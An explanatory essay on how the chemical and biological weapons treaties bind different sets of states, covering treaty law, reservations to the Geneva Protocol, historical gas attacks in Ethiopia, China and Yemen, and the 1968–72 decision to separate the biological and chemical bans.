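# When Overlapping Arms-Control Treaties Have Different Members: Chemical and Biological Weapons, and Frontier AI

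## How a treaty binds its members and not other states

An arms-control treaty is an agreement among states to limit or give up a weapon. It binds only the states that join it, and each state decides for itself whether to join. Three such treaties deal with chemical and biological weapons: the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Their subjects overlap but their members differ, so a state may have promised never to possess chemical weapons but made no such promise about biological weapons. Governments have also begun to make agreements about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and not every state joins those either.

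A state becomes a member of a treaty by signing and then ratifying it, by acceding to it without having signed it, or by succeeding to the membership of a predecessor state. Here, a signatory is a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty, and so is not yet a member. A membership mismatch exists when treaties on the same or related weapons bind different sets of states.

The mismatch between the two conventions is small when counted in states. Each is open to 197 states: the 193 members of the United Nations plus the Cook Islands, Niue, Palestine and the Holy See. The biological convention has 189 members, according to the *Universalization toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The two newest, Comoros and Kiribati, joined in February and May 2025 (CBW Events, 2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW),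 which implements the chemical convention, counts 193 members. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, gives the same number for late November 2026. The Geneva Protocol has fewer members. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counted 146 on 1 April 2025, and AMPEID's online treaty reference, *Geneva Protocol*, gives the same number.

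Ten states are missing from one or both conventions. The table combines UNODA's list of states missing from the biological convention with a list for the chemical convention kept by the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington.

| State | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | signatory (1972) | neither signed nor joined |
| Israel | neither signed nor joined | signatory (1993) |
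| North Korea | member since 1987 | neither signed nor joined |
| South Sudan | member since 2023 | neither signed nor joined |
| Chad | neither signed nor joined | member since 2004 |
| Djibouti | neither signed nor joined | member since 2006 |
| Eritrea | neither signed nor joined | member since 2000 |
| Haiti | signatory (1972) | member since 2006 |
| Somalia | signatory (1972) | member since 2013 |
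| Syria | signatory (1972) | member since 2013 |

Egypt and Israel each signed the convention that the other did not, and neither ratified the one it signed. The remaining non-members differ much more than the table suggests. The chair of the biological convention's yearly meeting, who reports on absent states, expects no early action from Egypt or Israel and notes that Chad has started the process. The chair says the other five want information or assistance or have other priorities, a diplomatic description that covers both Djibouti and Syria, which has a history of chemical weapons. The cost of membership can't be the obstacle. UNODA estimates it at 21 dollars each for Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia, 2,954 dollars for Egypt and 11,922 dollars for Israel.

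The number of states outside a treaty is also a poor measure of how much their absence matters. A government that has a weapon, or wants to keep the option of one, has more reason to refuse to join than a government with nothing to give up. The four states out of 197 that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention could in principle hold every chemical weapon left in the world. The OPCW argues for full membership because only then can anyone be sure that states have declared and destroyed all their chemical arsenals.

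### What the three treaties ban, and who checks

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves its members free to develop, produce and store them. Members agree to be bound "as between themselves", and many joined with reservations, which are statements limiting what the treaty requires of them. The Protocol created no inspectors, but Zanders recounts that in 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, it provided the legal basis for what is now called the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. That power does not depend on membership of either convention, but it applies only when someone alleges that a weapon was used and does not include a right to search for stockpiles.

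Members of the biological convention undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the equipment to deliver them as weapons. (A toxin is a poison of the kind living organisms produce, even if it was made in a laboratory.) The first article does not list use, but members have read a ban on use into the convention because a state could hardly use these weapons without first possessing them, which the convention forbids.

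The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiating room in Geneva, notes that many people call the convention weak because it lacks an institution and formal verification, but also says it has played a large part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. Negotiators worked for years on a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 took up verification again, along with six other subjects. It works by consensus, and it scheduled its tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, just before the members' annual meeting on 14–16 December. In the meantime, members rely on annual reports about themselves, which UNODA collects each April and which cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks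 and vaccine plants, among other things.

The chemical convention bans possession and use, and it requires members to destroy the weapons they have. It is the only one of the three treaties with an inspectorate. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the OPCW, whose staff visit the sites, watch the destruction and check parts of the civilian chemical industry. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for an inspection at short notice. The system does not cover non-members, which have made no declarations and have not agreed to visits.

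Inspection can fail for reasons unrelated to membership. In November 2026 the OPCW's head told members that about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, and asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, TASS reported. If a factory in a member state goes without a visit that month, the cause is late payment. The biological convention has no inspectors for any of its 189 members, and eight more accessions would not change that. When harm follows from something no inspector saw, an analyst has to rule out late payment and the lack of inspectors before blaming non-membership.

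### Three states and two treaties

The general rules on treaties are set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which took effect in 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. The Vienna Convention formally covers only treaties concluded after it took effect, which excludes the Geneva Protocol and the biological convention. Lawyers still generally apply its main rules to older treaties and to non-members, because they think those rules restate law that all states already followed.

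In an invented example, three neighbouring states, Arden, Borland and Corvia, have joined a Use Treaty, whose members promise not to use a certain weapon against one another. Arden and Borland, but not Corvia, later also join a Possession Treaty, whose members promise never to make, keep or use the weapon under any circumstances.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. Corvia may therefore build a stockpile. Arden can protest, but it cannot accuse Corvia of violating the Possession Treaty, which Corvia never joined. Corvia also has no right under the treaty to demand that Arden destroy its own stocks; only Borland has that right.

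Article 30(4) covers states that have joined different sets of treaties on the same subject. Arden and Borland have joined both treaties, so both apply between them, and the later one prevails where they conflict. Arden and Corvia share only the Use Treaty, so only that treaty applies between them. Arden therefore owes its two neighbours different duties. The same rule applies to the United States and North Korea. The United States has joined all three treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but North Korea has joined only the Geneva Protocol and the biological convention, so their treaty duties to each other on these weapons come from those two texts and not from the chemical convention.

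Suppose Corvia joined the Use Treaty with a reservation that lets it use the weapon if an enemy uses it first. Under Article 21, once another member has accepted a reservation, it changes the treaty for both states in their relations with each other. Corvia has kept the freedom to retaliate against Arden, so Arden gains the same freedom against Corvia. The treaty stays the same between Arden and Borland, neither of which made a reservation.

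If Corvia attacks Arden with the weapon, the Use Treaty, as altered by the reservation, allows Arden to respond in kind. The Possession Treaty still forbids this, because Arden promised Borland never to hold or use the weapon, and Corvia's attack does not release Arden from that promise.

The two modern conventions put their members in Arden's position. According to Zanders, they differ from the Geneva Protocol in that each member commits itself separately, in words close to "never under any circumstances", so the ban holds regardless of what another member or a non-member does. Most Protocol members that had reserved a right to retaliate have since withdrawn the reservation to avoid contradicting the conventions.

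The effect of a difference in membership depends on the kind of promise the treaty contains. If members make the promise only to each other, the treaty leaves a member and an outsider free to use the weapon against each other. An unconditional promise still binds the member, which must stay disarmed even if a neighbour outside the treaty need not disarm. This is safer for other states, though the member may disagree.

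A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has fewer obligations than a member. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Israel has this duty under the chemical convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have it under the biological one, at least if the rule is part of general international law and so applies to a treaty from 1972. It is unclear how much the duty demands, but building up a new arsenal would probably breach it, while keeping an old one might not. Signatories do not have to make declarations or accept inspections.

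### Rules that reach outsiders

The main exception to Article 34 is customary international law, which binds all states whether or not they joined a treaty. A lawyer who claims that a custom exists has to show both that states generally follow a practice and that they believe the law requires it. If states all avoided a weapon only because it was useless or too expensive, their restraint would not establish a legal rule. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to become binding on non-members as custom.

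The preamble to the *Geneva Protocol* (1925), in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy, gives as one aim that the prohibition should be "universally accepted as a part of International Law". Zanders writes that most countries and legal scholars now think this has happened, and that the ban binds even states that never joined the Protocol. If they are right, the roughly 51 states outside the Protocol are not free to use gas against an enemy, and its lower membership matters less than it first seems to.

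Custom helps most with the use of these weapons. The Protocol did not cover possession, so a custom that grew out of it does not prove that a state outside the conventions must give up its stocks. That claim needs separate evidence, and the behaviour of the states that keep open the option of having such weapons counts against it. International lawyers also commonly accept that a state which objected openly and steadily while a custom was forming can be exempt from it. Custom can make an attack unlawful, but it creates no organisation and does not oblige a state to file declarations or admit inspectors.

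The UN Security Council can also impose duties on a state that has refused a particular weapons treaty, because all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its binding decisions. For example, UNODA describes Resolution 1540 of 2004 as requiring every state to adopt and enforce laws against the making, acquiring or use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Egypt and Israel therefore have this duty too. However, the resolution does not restrict governments' own arsenals, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto a decision that would go further.

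### Five ways a mismatch could do harm

These rules suggest five effects that a mismatch in membership might have. They are hypotheses to check against the history of the three treaties. The test in each case is whether the harm would still have followed if the missing state had joined and everything else had stayed the same. If that state would have cheated as a member, or if no inspector would have come anyway, membership made no difference.

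1. **Obligations between members only.** A state keeps its promise to fellow members and treats everyone else as fair game. For this to explain an attack, the victim or the attacker must have been outside the treaty at the time, and there should be some sign that the attacker cared about the legal position. An attacker that also breaks its word to members is simply a violator.

2. **A ban on one weapon but not its relative.** States find it easier to agree on one of two related weapons, ban that one, and leave the other open for years. Work may then move to the weapon without a ban. The split can also confuse matters after a suspected attack, when nobody knows which kind of agent was involved and therefore which treaty applies. Toxins are the obvious trouble spot, since they are poisons that come from living things.

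3. **Inspection gaps.** An inspection gap is a place or activity that a treaty's inspectors may not examine because the state concerned is not a member. It does harm if something dangerous goes on there that inspectors could have found, and also if a harmless state can't prove that it is harmless. The effect presupposes inspectors, so only the chemical convention can have such gaps at present.

4. **Linkage.** A state refuses to join one treaty until another state joins that treaty or a different one. Two states that do this to each other can stay outside for decades, each giving the other as its reason. The difficulty for an observer is sincerity: a government that wants to keep a weapon for its own purposes has every reason to present its refusal as a bargaining position, because a bargaining position sounds better.

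5. **Exit because of a non-member.** Both conventions let a member withdraw on about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. An outsider's arsenal next door might qualify. Here the mismatch would spread, since each departure adds another armed outsider and gives the remaining members a stronger reason to leave. Evidence for this effect would be an actual withdrawal, or at least a serious threat of one that names the non-member.

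These effects need different remedies. More accessions would close an inspection gap, but as long as one important state stayed out, they would not solve the problem of obligations that apply only between members. Rewriting the promise so that it applies toward all states would solve that problem immediately, even if no other state joined. It may also make withdrawal more tempting, because members would give up the right to respond in kind.

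### The case for overlap

Much of the academic writing on overlapping institutions takes a more favorable view of different memberships than the discussion so far, which has assumed they are a defect. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a set of institutions that partly cover the same subject, with none in charge of the others. Robert Keohane and Victor later argued, about climate agreements, that a regime complex can adapt better than a single comprehensive treaty, and that it may be the best available option when states' interests differ too much for them to agree on one text. A state that refuses one agreement may still accept another, and if one agreement breaks down, the others continue.

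In the same literature, Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier described the opposite worry in 2009, that overlap lets governments choose the body most likely to favour them, move a dispute to a friendlier one, or create a rule in one body to undermine a rule in another. In arms control, an easy way to do this would be to join the treaty that has no inspectors, point to that membership as proof of good faith, and stay out of the treaty that has them.

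The treaties on chemical and biological weapons work in some ways like a deliberate backup. Each convention has a clause preserving states' obligations under the Geneva Protocol, so the newer and stricter promise does not cancel the older one. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Syria are each outside at least one convention, but all four belong to the Protocol and are still bound by a treaty promise about use. Toxins fall under both conventions, so a state that has joined only one still may not hold toxin weapons. This applies to Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia and Syria, which joined only the chemical convention, and to North Korea and South Sudan, which joined only the biological one. Only Egypt and Israel have no binding treaty ban on possessing toxin weapons.

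A second treaty provides a backup only if it includes the missing state and covers the same act, and the chemical convention covers toxins but not germs. Verification also varies. The six states outside the biological convention are subject to OPCW inspection for toxins, but North Korea's promise about toxins falls under the biological convention, which has no inspectors. For Egypt and Israel, the fallback is the Protocol's ban on use, with an investigation by the Secretary-General after an alleged attack. That ban has value because use is what kills people, but it lets both states keep any stocks they may have.

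## The 1925 Geneva Protocol as a promise between members

Governments had tried to ban gas before 1925, and the earlier bans also held only among the states that had accepted them. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they adopted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, which is in the treaty archive of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The declaration's members promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in a war between members, and it would end as soon as a non-member joined either side.

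Lawyers call this a general participation clause. Without it, if an outsider entered a war on Germany's side, France would unfairly have to abstain from using gas even though one of its enemies had never promised to do the same. The clause released everyone from the ban in that case, but this meant that one small latecomer could end the ban for all the belligerents. That became more likely as a war drew in more states. If 74% of states were members, which is the Geneva Protocol's share today, ten belligerents picked at random would all be members only about one time in twenty.

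The 1907 Hague convention on land warfare banned "poison or poisoned weapons", but it applied only if every belligerent was a member. The Netherlands is the depositary of the Hague treaties, which means it keeps their official papers. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* lists Turkey, Italy, Bulgaria and Greece as signatories that never ratified. It lists no ratification by Serbia, which Austria-Hungary attacked in July 1914. Because Serbia was a belligerent from the start, the convention, read literally, never applied during the First World War.

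The gas declaration had more complete membership. The depositary's list, in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*, includes Germany, Austria-Hungary, Turkey, France, Belgium, Russia, Britain and Japan, as well as Serbia under the later name of Yugoslavia. It omits the old principality of Montenegro, but other lists give that state's ratification as October 1900. Every state in the war was therefore a member when Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, so the participation clause had not been triggered.

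Japan ratified the declaration on 6 October 1900, according to the depositary's record. NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, calls the two limiting sentences "exit" clauses and counts Japan among the major powers that had not ratified. If that were right, the declaration would have lapsed when Japan went to war with Germany in August 1914, eight months before Ypres.

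The participation clause was a bad rule, but it did not cause the gas war. It took effect in April 1917, when the United States, which had never joined the declaration, entered the war. By then gas had been in use for two years. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, says gas was released against enemy lines every day from the first chlorine attack to the last day of the war. Germany's defenders relied on the declaration's wording instead of the clause. They argued that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that the gas at Ypres had not come from projectiles. The legal historian Miloš Vec, in *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law*, describes a debate after Ypres that drew on the Hague treaties and on the much older rules against poison.

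### From The Hague to Geneva

By 1925, according to The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90*, no text open to all countries had replaced the defunct declaration. The nearest attempt was a treaty that the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan concluded in Washington in 1922. *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a legal study of chemical and biological warfare by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), prints the treaty's article on gas, in which the five powers agreed to be bound "as between themselves". France did not ratify the treaty, for reasons unrelated to gas, and it never took effect. In 1925 the drafters of the Geneva Protocol reused the phrase "as between themselves".

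The Geneva Protocol left out the participation clause, under which a single non-member entering a war ended the ban for everyone. The Protocol's ban does not cover a non-member that enters a war, but the members already fighting must still observe it toward one another.

Many governments still wanted their position in writing, and France, the first to ratify, set the pattern in 1926. The reservation that Britain made in 1930 appears, with most of the others from the period, in Tractatenblad's *Protocol nopens de chemische en bacteriologische oorlog* (1955), from the Dutch government's treaty gazette. It has two parts:

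- **A members-only clause.** The Protocol binds Britain only toward "those Powers and States which have both signed and ratified the Protocol" or have acceded to it.
- **A release clause.** The Protocol stops binding Britain toward an enemy if that enemy's forces, or "the armed forces of whose allies, fail to respect the prohibitions".

The members-only clause added little, since the Protocol's text already describes its obligations as between members. The release clause brought back a milder form of the 1899 Hague rule. Under the Hague rule, the ban ended once a non-member entered the war, while under the British text the non-member also had to be an enemy's ally and use gas.

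Governments adjusted the formula to suit their own concerns. The Netherlands reserved a right to retaliate with chemical weapons only, so it remained bound not to use germ weapons even if an enemy violated the Protocol. The reservations of Canada, Romania and the Soviet Union mentioned allies in fact as well as in law. When Communist China recognised the Protocol in 1952, it undertook to observe it provided that "all the other contracting and acceding Powers" did so too. Read literally, this condition might have released China from its obligations to all of them if any one of them violated the Protocol.

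Israel's 1969 reservation went furthest. As published in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1971), it also covers "regular or irregular forces or groups or individuals operating from" an enemy state's territory. If a guerrilla group based in an enemy state attacked with gas, Israel would therefore be free to use gas against that state, even if its government had not ordered the attack. Syria had joined two months earlier, declaring that its membership implied neither recognition of Israel nor any relationship with it under the Protocol.

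### How much the members-only limit costs

One way to measure the limit is to count ordered pairs of states, treating France's duty toward Angola as separate from Angola's duty toward France. With 197 states, that gives 197 × 196 = 38,612 pairs.

The Protocol has 146 members. If each had promised never to use these weapons against anybody, the ban would cover 146 × 196 = 28,616 pairs of attacker and target, or 74% of the possible pairs among 197 states. If each owes the duty only to other members, it covers 146 × 145 = 21,170 pairs, or 55%. The difference is the 7,446 pairs in which a member attacks one of the 51 non-members. In the remaining 26% of pairs, the attacker is a non-member, and the treaty does not cover them in either case.

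The loss of 19 percentage points is an upper bound, because many states made no such reservation. Of the 44 members listed in the Tractatenblad of 1955, counting China once, 17 had limited the ban to their dealings with other members and 27 had not. A state that joined without conditions, such as Italy or Egypt, could be understood to have accepted the ban toward all states. Zanders takes the stricter view that the words "as between themselves" limit the duty for every member, with or without a reservation, which would make the loss the full 19 points.

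The coverage lost by limiting the promise to members also depends on how many states have joined. If members make up a share *p* of all states, an unconditional promise covers a share *p* of the pairs of attacker and target, and a members-only promise covers about *p*². The gap is widest when half of all states have joined, at 50% against 25%, and shrinks to nothing as membership becomes universal. In the mid-1960s the Protocol had about 50 members, by SIPRI's figures, and the United Nations had about 120. The two shares were roughly 41% and 17%, so the limit removed more coverage then than it does now.

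The count weights every pair of states equally, though most pairs will never fight. We need the historical record to tell whether the missing pairs led to any gas attacks.

### Ethiopia, China and Yemen

In 1973, SIPRI regarded only three important cases of chemical warfare since the First World War as definitely known: Italy's attacks on Ethiopia, Japan's attacks on China, and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. It treated Egypt's alleged use of gas in Yemen as unproven. In the Ethiopian, Chinese and Yemeni wars, the two sides were in different positions under the Protocol. The table gives the dates from the Tractatenblad and the United Nations Treaty Series, which both relay notices from France, the Protocol's depositary.

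| War | State that used gas, or allegedly did | Country attacked | Protocol in force between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy: member since 3 April 1928 | Ethiopia: member since 18 September 1935 | yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan: signatory, ratified on 21 May 1970 | China: member since 7 August 1929 | no |
| Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt: member since 6 December 1928 | Yemen: joined on 17 March 1971 | no |

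In the last weeks before the invasion, Ethiopia acceded to the Hague convention on land war on 5 August 1935, to the 1899 gas declaration on 9 August and, according to the Tractatenblad, to the Protocol on 18 September. Some lists date the last accession to 7 October, four days after Italian troops crossed the border, but the difference doesn't matter in practice because the main gas attacks began in December. The Tractatenblad notes that Ethiopia should have ratified the Protocol instead of acceding, since it had signed in 1925. Italy had also belonged to the 1899 declaration since 1900, so two treaties forbade it to drop gas bombs on Ethiopia.

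Italy dropped gas on Ethiopia anyway. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in 1936, foreign Red Cross staff had treated the injured, and the Italian government admitted the use of gas in 1996. During the war, Italy claimed a legal right of reprisal, saying that Ethiopians had tortured and killed Italian prisoners. That argument was weak because Italy had joined the Protocol without a reservation, and even the British formula would have released it only if Ethiopia had used gas first. SIPRI accepts no lawful use of these weapons except in reprisal for the use of gas. Membership in the Protocol did not stop the Italian attacks, but it gave Ethiopia a solid complaint to bring to the League, which had already imposed limited sanctions over the invasion and added none for the gas.

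**China** is the case where the difference in membership most appears to explain the use of banned weapons. China had joined the Protocol on 7 August 1929, or 24 August according to the United Nations Treaty Series. Japan had signed but not ratified it, so the Protocol did not oblige Japan to refrain from using these weapons against China. Japanese forces used chemical weapons repeatedly in China, and Japanese units also spread disease there.

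Other treaties did cover the two countries. Japan ratified the 1899 gas declaration in 1900, and China did so in 1904. Japan also joined the 1907 convention, which banned poison, in 1911, and China joined it in 1917. As long as the two countries fought only each other, no non-member was in the war to trigger a participation clause.

Japan could still have argued that the gas declaration did not bind it. The declaration applied only in a "war", and neither side declared war in 1937. China did so on 9 December 1941, one day after the United States, which was not a member of the declaration. On the narrowest reading, the promise began to apply only then and lapsed almost immediately because a non-member had joined the war. There is little sign that the Japanese government cared about such points. Its usual public response was to deny using poison gas, which it could do regardless of which treaties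 it had ratified.

Japan's treatment of its other enemies is better evidence. Japan used gas widely against the Chinese, who could not retaliate in kind, and hardly at all against British or American forces, who could. Britain had joined the Protocol and the United States had not, so a government guided by membership would have treated the two differently. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. Had Japan ratified the Protocol, its attacks would have breached one more treaty, but Italy's use of gas after ratifying gives little reason to think they would have stopped.

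Egypt's alleged use of gas in Yemen fits the pattern of a promise between members only, at least formally. Egypt had been a member since 1928, but Yemen did not join until 1971. Saudi Arabia, which backed the Yemeni royalists Egypt was fighting, joined on 27 January 1971. SIPRI found the evidence inconclusive and recorded that the allegations had been denied. Later histories mostly accept that Egypt used gas, partly because of what Red Cross doctors reported in 1967 after visiting a bombed village. No UN investigators went to settle the matter because the Secretary-General's Mechanism did not exist yet.

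The Protocol might not have protected the victims even if Yemen had joined in 1960. Egypt was fighting alongside Yemen's republican government against royalist forces inside the country. According to SIPRI, the Protocol itself does not apply to armed conflicts without an international character, and Zanders also puts insurgent groups outside its protection. Egypt could therefore have cited Yemen's absence or the royalists' status as a legal defence, but it denied the facts instead. A government might do that because it thought the world would condemn gas whether or not the treaty applied, or because it simply wanted to avoid trouble, so the case shows a gap in the law but not that anyone used it.

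In all three wars, the attacked side had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. That predicts who suffered gas attacks better than membership in the Protocol does. But three wars are a small sample, and they cannot show how often the Protocol restrained a government that would otherwise have used gas, because a decision not to attack leaves little evidence.

### The United States outside, and the dispute over Vietnam

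The United States had proposed a ban at Washington and signed the Protocol in 1925, but it did not join for fifty years. The army's chemical service and the American Chemical Society lobbied against the Protocol, and the Senate did not approve it. So during the Second World War the United States, the largest industrial power, had no obligations under the Protocol, and members that had limited their own obligations to other members were not bound toward it. Even so, American policy was to use gas only in retaliation. By the end of 1972 the Protocol had 89 members, and SIPRI called the United States the only important country still missing.

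The United States' absence from the Protocol became an issue in Vietnam, where American forces and their allies used tear gas and other irritants, as well as herbicides that destroyed crops and forest cover. American officials accepted that chemical warfare was illegal in general but argued that neither the Protocol nor customary law covered these particular agents. SIPRI reports that Washington did not use the obvious legal defence, that the Protocol did not bind non-members, or claim that the rules did not apply because the war was irregular.

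The argument was over whether "other" in the Protocol's ban on "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" meant every other gas or only gases of a similarly deadly kind. SIPRI considers that governments settled on the broad meaning in 1930, at least for irritants. Herbicides were a harder case because the drafters had hardly thought about chemical attacks on plants. SIPRI argues that the ban covers them because the drafters chose the widest definition they could find, intending it to cover agents not yet invented.

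When lawyers interpret a treaty, they may consider how its members have applied it, but an outsider's practice does not count. Because the United States was not a member, it could use tear gas for years without changing the meaning of the Protocol. It could still weaken the corresponding customary rule, which depends on the conduct of all states. SIPRI worried that the United States would bring uncertainty into the treaty if it joined, since most members held the broad view and it would be a powerful new member with the narrow one. The narrow view already had some support among members. Britain, a member since 1930, accepted that the ban covered tear gas but made an exception for one modern irritant, CS.

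The UN General Assembly took up the matter twice. In December 1966 it called for all states to observe the Protocol's principles, with no votes against, because the final wording left the tear-gas question open. Resolution 2603 A of 1969 addressed that question by declaring that the ban in international armed conflicts extended to any chemical agent used for its toxic effects on people, animals or plants. By SIPRI's count, 80 states voted for it, four voted against, and 36 abstained. A third of the participating states thus declined to endorse the broad reading, although Canada, the Netherlands and Norway later moved toward it. Some delegations had wanted the text to cover all armed conflicts. Others feared that outsiders would then accuse them of chemical warfare when their police used tear gas, so the text was limited to international conflicts.

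Membership mattered less in Vietnam than American isolation suggests. If the United States had ratified the Protocol in 1926, it could still have made the same argument about the word "other", as Britain did as a member. The American delegate Hugh Gibson had already objected to treating tear gas as banned at disarmament talks in Geneva in 1930. The controversy also helped the Protocol gain members. It grew from about 50 members to about 90 in the five years to the end of 1971, which SIPRI attributes to publicity about chemical weapons, particularly their open use in Vietnam. A powerful outsider's conduct can evidently lead states to join a treaty, as well as give them a reason to leave.

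President Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate in August 1970, but the dispute over its meaning delayed ratification. The United States ratified it in 1975, after President Ford had renounced the first use of herbicides in war and of riot-control agents in most military situations. The U.S. reservation kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not with biological ones, much like the Dutch reservation of 1930. The Chemical Weapons Convention later banned riot-control agents as a method of warfare but allowed police to use them.

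### The end of most reservations

Ireland withdrew its reservations early. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* (1972), the withdrawal took effect on 10 February 1972, two months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Australia withdrew its reservation in 1986, Czechoslovakia in 1990, Bulgaria and Chile in 1991, France in 1996, Belgium in 1997 and Estonia in 1999. Canada withdrew its reservation for biological weapons in 1991 and for chemical weapons in 1999.

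Zanders gives no number for the reservations that remain, and decolonisation makes an exact count difficult. Jamaica, Cyprus and Malta, for example, took over Britain's membership at independence without making clear whether they also took over its reservation. SIPRI reports the usual legal view that a new state inherits a reservation along with the treaty unless it rejects the reservation, but suspects that most of these governments never considered the question.

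For most states the number matters little in practice, because an old reservation to the Protocol cannot revive a right they gave up by joining both modern conventions. A surviving reservation has an effect only for a state outside at least one of the conventions. Israel is a party to neither, and its 1969 reservation still stands.

### Has custom closed the gap?

If the ban on use has become customary law, it covers every pair of states, and the 19 points lost to the members-only limit no longer matter. SIPRI argued in 1973 that the ban had become customary law. The Protocol at first created an additional duty only for its members. As more states joined, governments came to see it as a rule that no state could claim exemption from, and SIPRI considers this process complete by the late 1960s.

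SIPRI relies on both what states did and what they believed the law was. States had rarely used chemical weapons since 1918, and when they did, nearly all other governments treated the use as illegal. Almost all non-members, including the United States and Japan, then voted for the 1966 resolution. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, but SIPRI argues that this one recorded what the voting governments believed the law already was, rather than trying to make law. A state that voted for it can hardly claim afterwards that it is free to use gas because it never ratified the Protocol.

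The evidence on conduct is less clear. SIPRI mentions allegations from about 40 other conflicts and says nobody can tell how many were true. Its list of known cases omits Spain's gas attacks in Morocco in the 1920s, which historians have since documented. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s came later and was larger than anything in Yemen. The responses of the accused states still support SIPRI, because none of them defended a general right to use poison gas against a state outside the treaty. Japan and Egypt denied using gas, Italy said it was acting in reprisal, and the United States said the ban did not cover the chemical agents it used.

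SIPRI argues that custom is no weaker than a treaty in the law of war, because a violator of either faces protest, isolation, reprisals and perhaps a war-crimes trial. It adds that a custom exists only if states mostly follow it, while a treaty rule can be a mere paper promise. Italy's membership in 1935 is a fair illustration of such a promise.

If the customary ban was complete only in the late 1960s, it came too late for victims in Ethiopia and China, and it was still forming during the fighting in Yemen. Whether it covers civil wars is more contested. SIPRI thought it already did, because revulsion at these weapons does not depend on whether a war crosses a border. An appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal agreed in 1995, as did the Red Cross in 2005. The lawyers Jillian Blake and Aqsa Mahmud object that governments have kept using chemical weapons in internal conflicts,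 and that few national laws or military manuals forbid this.

Customary law also leaves the release clause in place. According to SIPRI, the customary rule bans first use by every state but, like the Protocol, still permits a state attacked with gas to retaliate in kind. Only states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention keep that freedom, which gives them a legal argument for holding a stockpile as a deterrent.

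## Laos, Cambodia and Iraq after biological and chemical weapons were split

The Geneva Protocol and the custom that grew out of it covered the use of chemical and biological weapons, but not stockpiles. Abolishing the weapons required a new treaty, and for most of the 1960s governments expected one text to cover both kinds, as the Protocol had. In 1968, according to UNODA, Britain suggested that negotiators in Geneva separate the two and concentrate on biological weapons first. A minister told the House of Lords that he thought progress was more likely if the two were treated separately, and that the consequences of biological warfare perhaps made that ban more urgent, according to Hansard, the British parliamentary record.

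CBW Events records that in July 1969 even the American delegate, James Leonard, told the conference that "we are not clear in our own minds" whether a separate biological treaty was desirable. In September the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a rival draft covering both chemical and biological weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the Soviet delegate argued that governments had always treated the two weapons together and that a ban on one might intensify the arms race in the other.

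The United States sided with Britain because armies valued chemical and biological weapons differently. Armies had used gas in modern wars, and many states kept it to deter an enemy from using it first. They were unlikely to give it up without reliable assurance that others had done the same, and nobody had yet worked out how to provide that assurance. Biological weapons had no comparable record in battle. President Nixon renounced them unconditionally in November 1969 and added toxins in February 1970, and the US Army began destroying its stocks in July 1971. A treaty would therefore require the United States to give up only what it had already decided to give up.

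On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies changed position and introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts in August, and in December the General Assembly commended the resulting convention by 110 votes to none. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

France abstained in the Assembly and refused to sign the convention. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* quotes the French delegate, who feared a policy of "disarmament without control". He said the convention banned weapons that nobody was likely to use and left each state to watch the others with its own means, which many states did not have. France passed a national law against biological weapons in 1972 instead. China called the convention a "sham" because it did not ban chemical weapons. Both countries joined only in 1984, France in September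 and China in November. Until then, two of the five governments that could veto a Security Council investigation of cheating had not accepted the convention.

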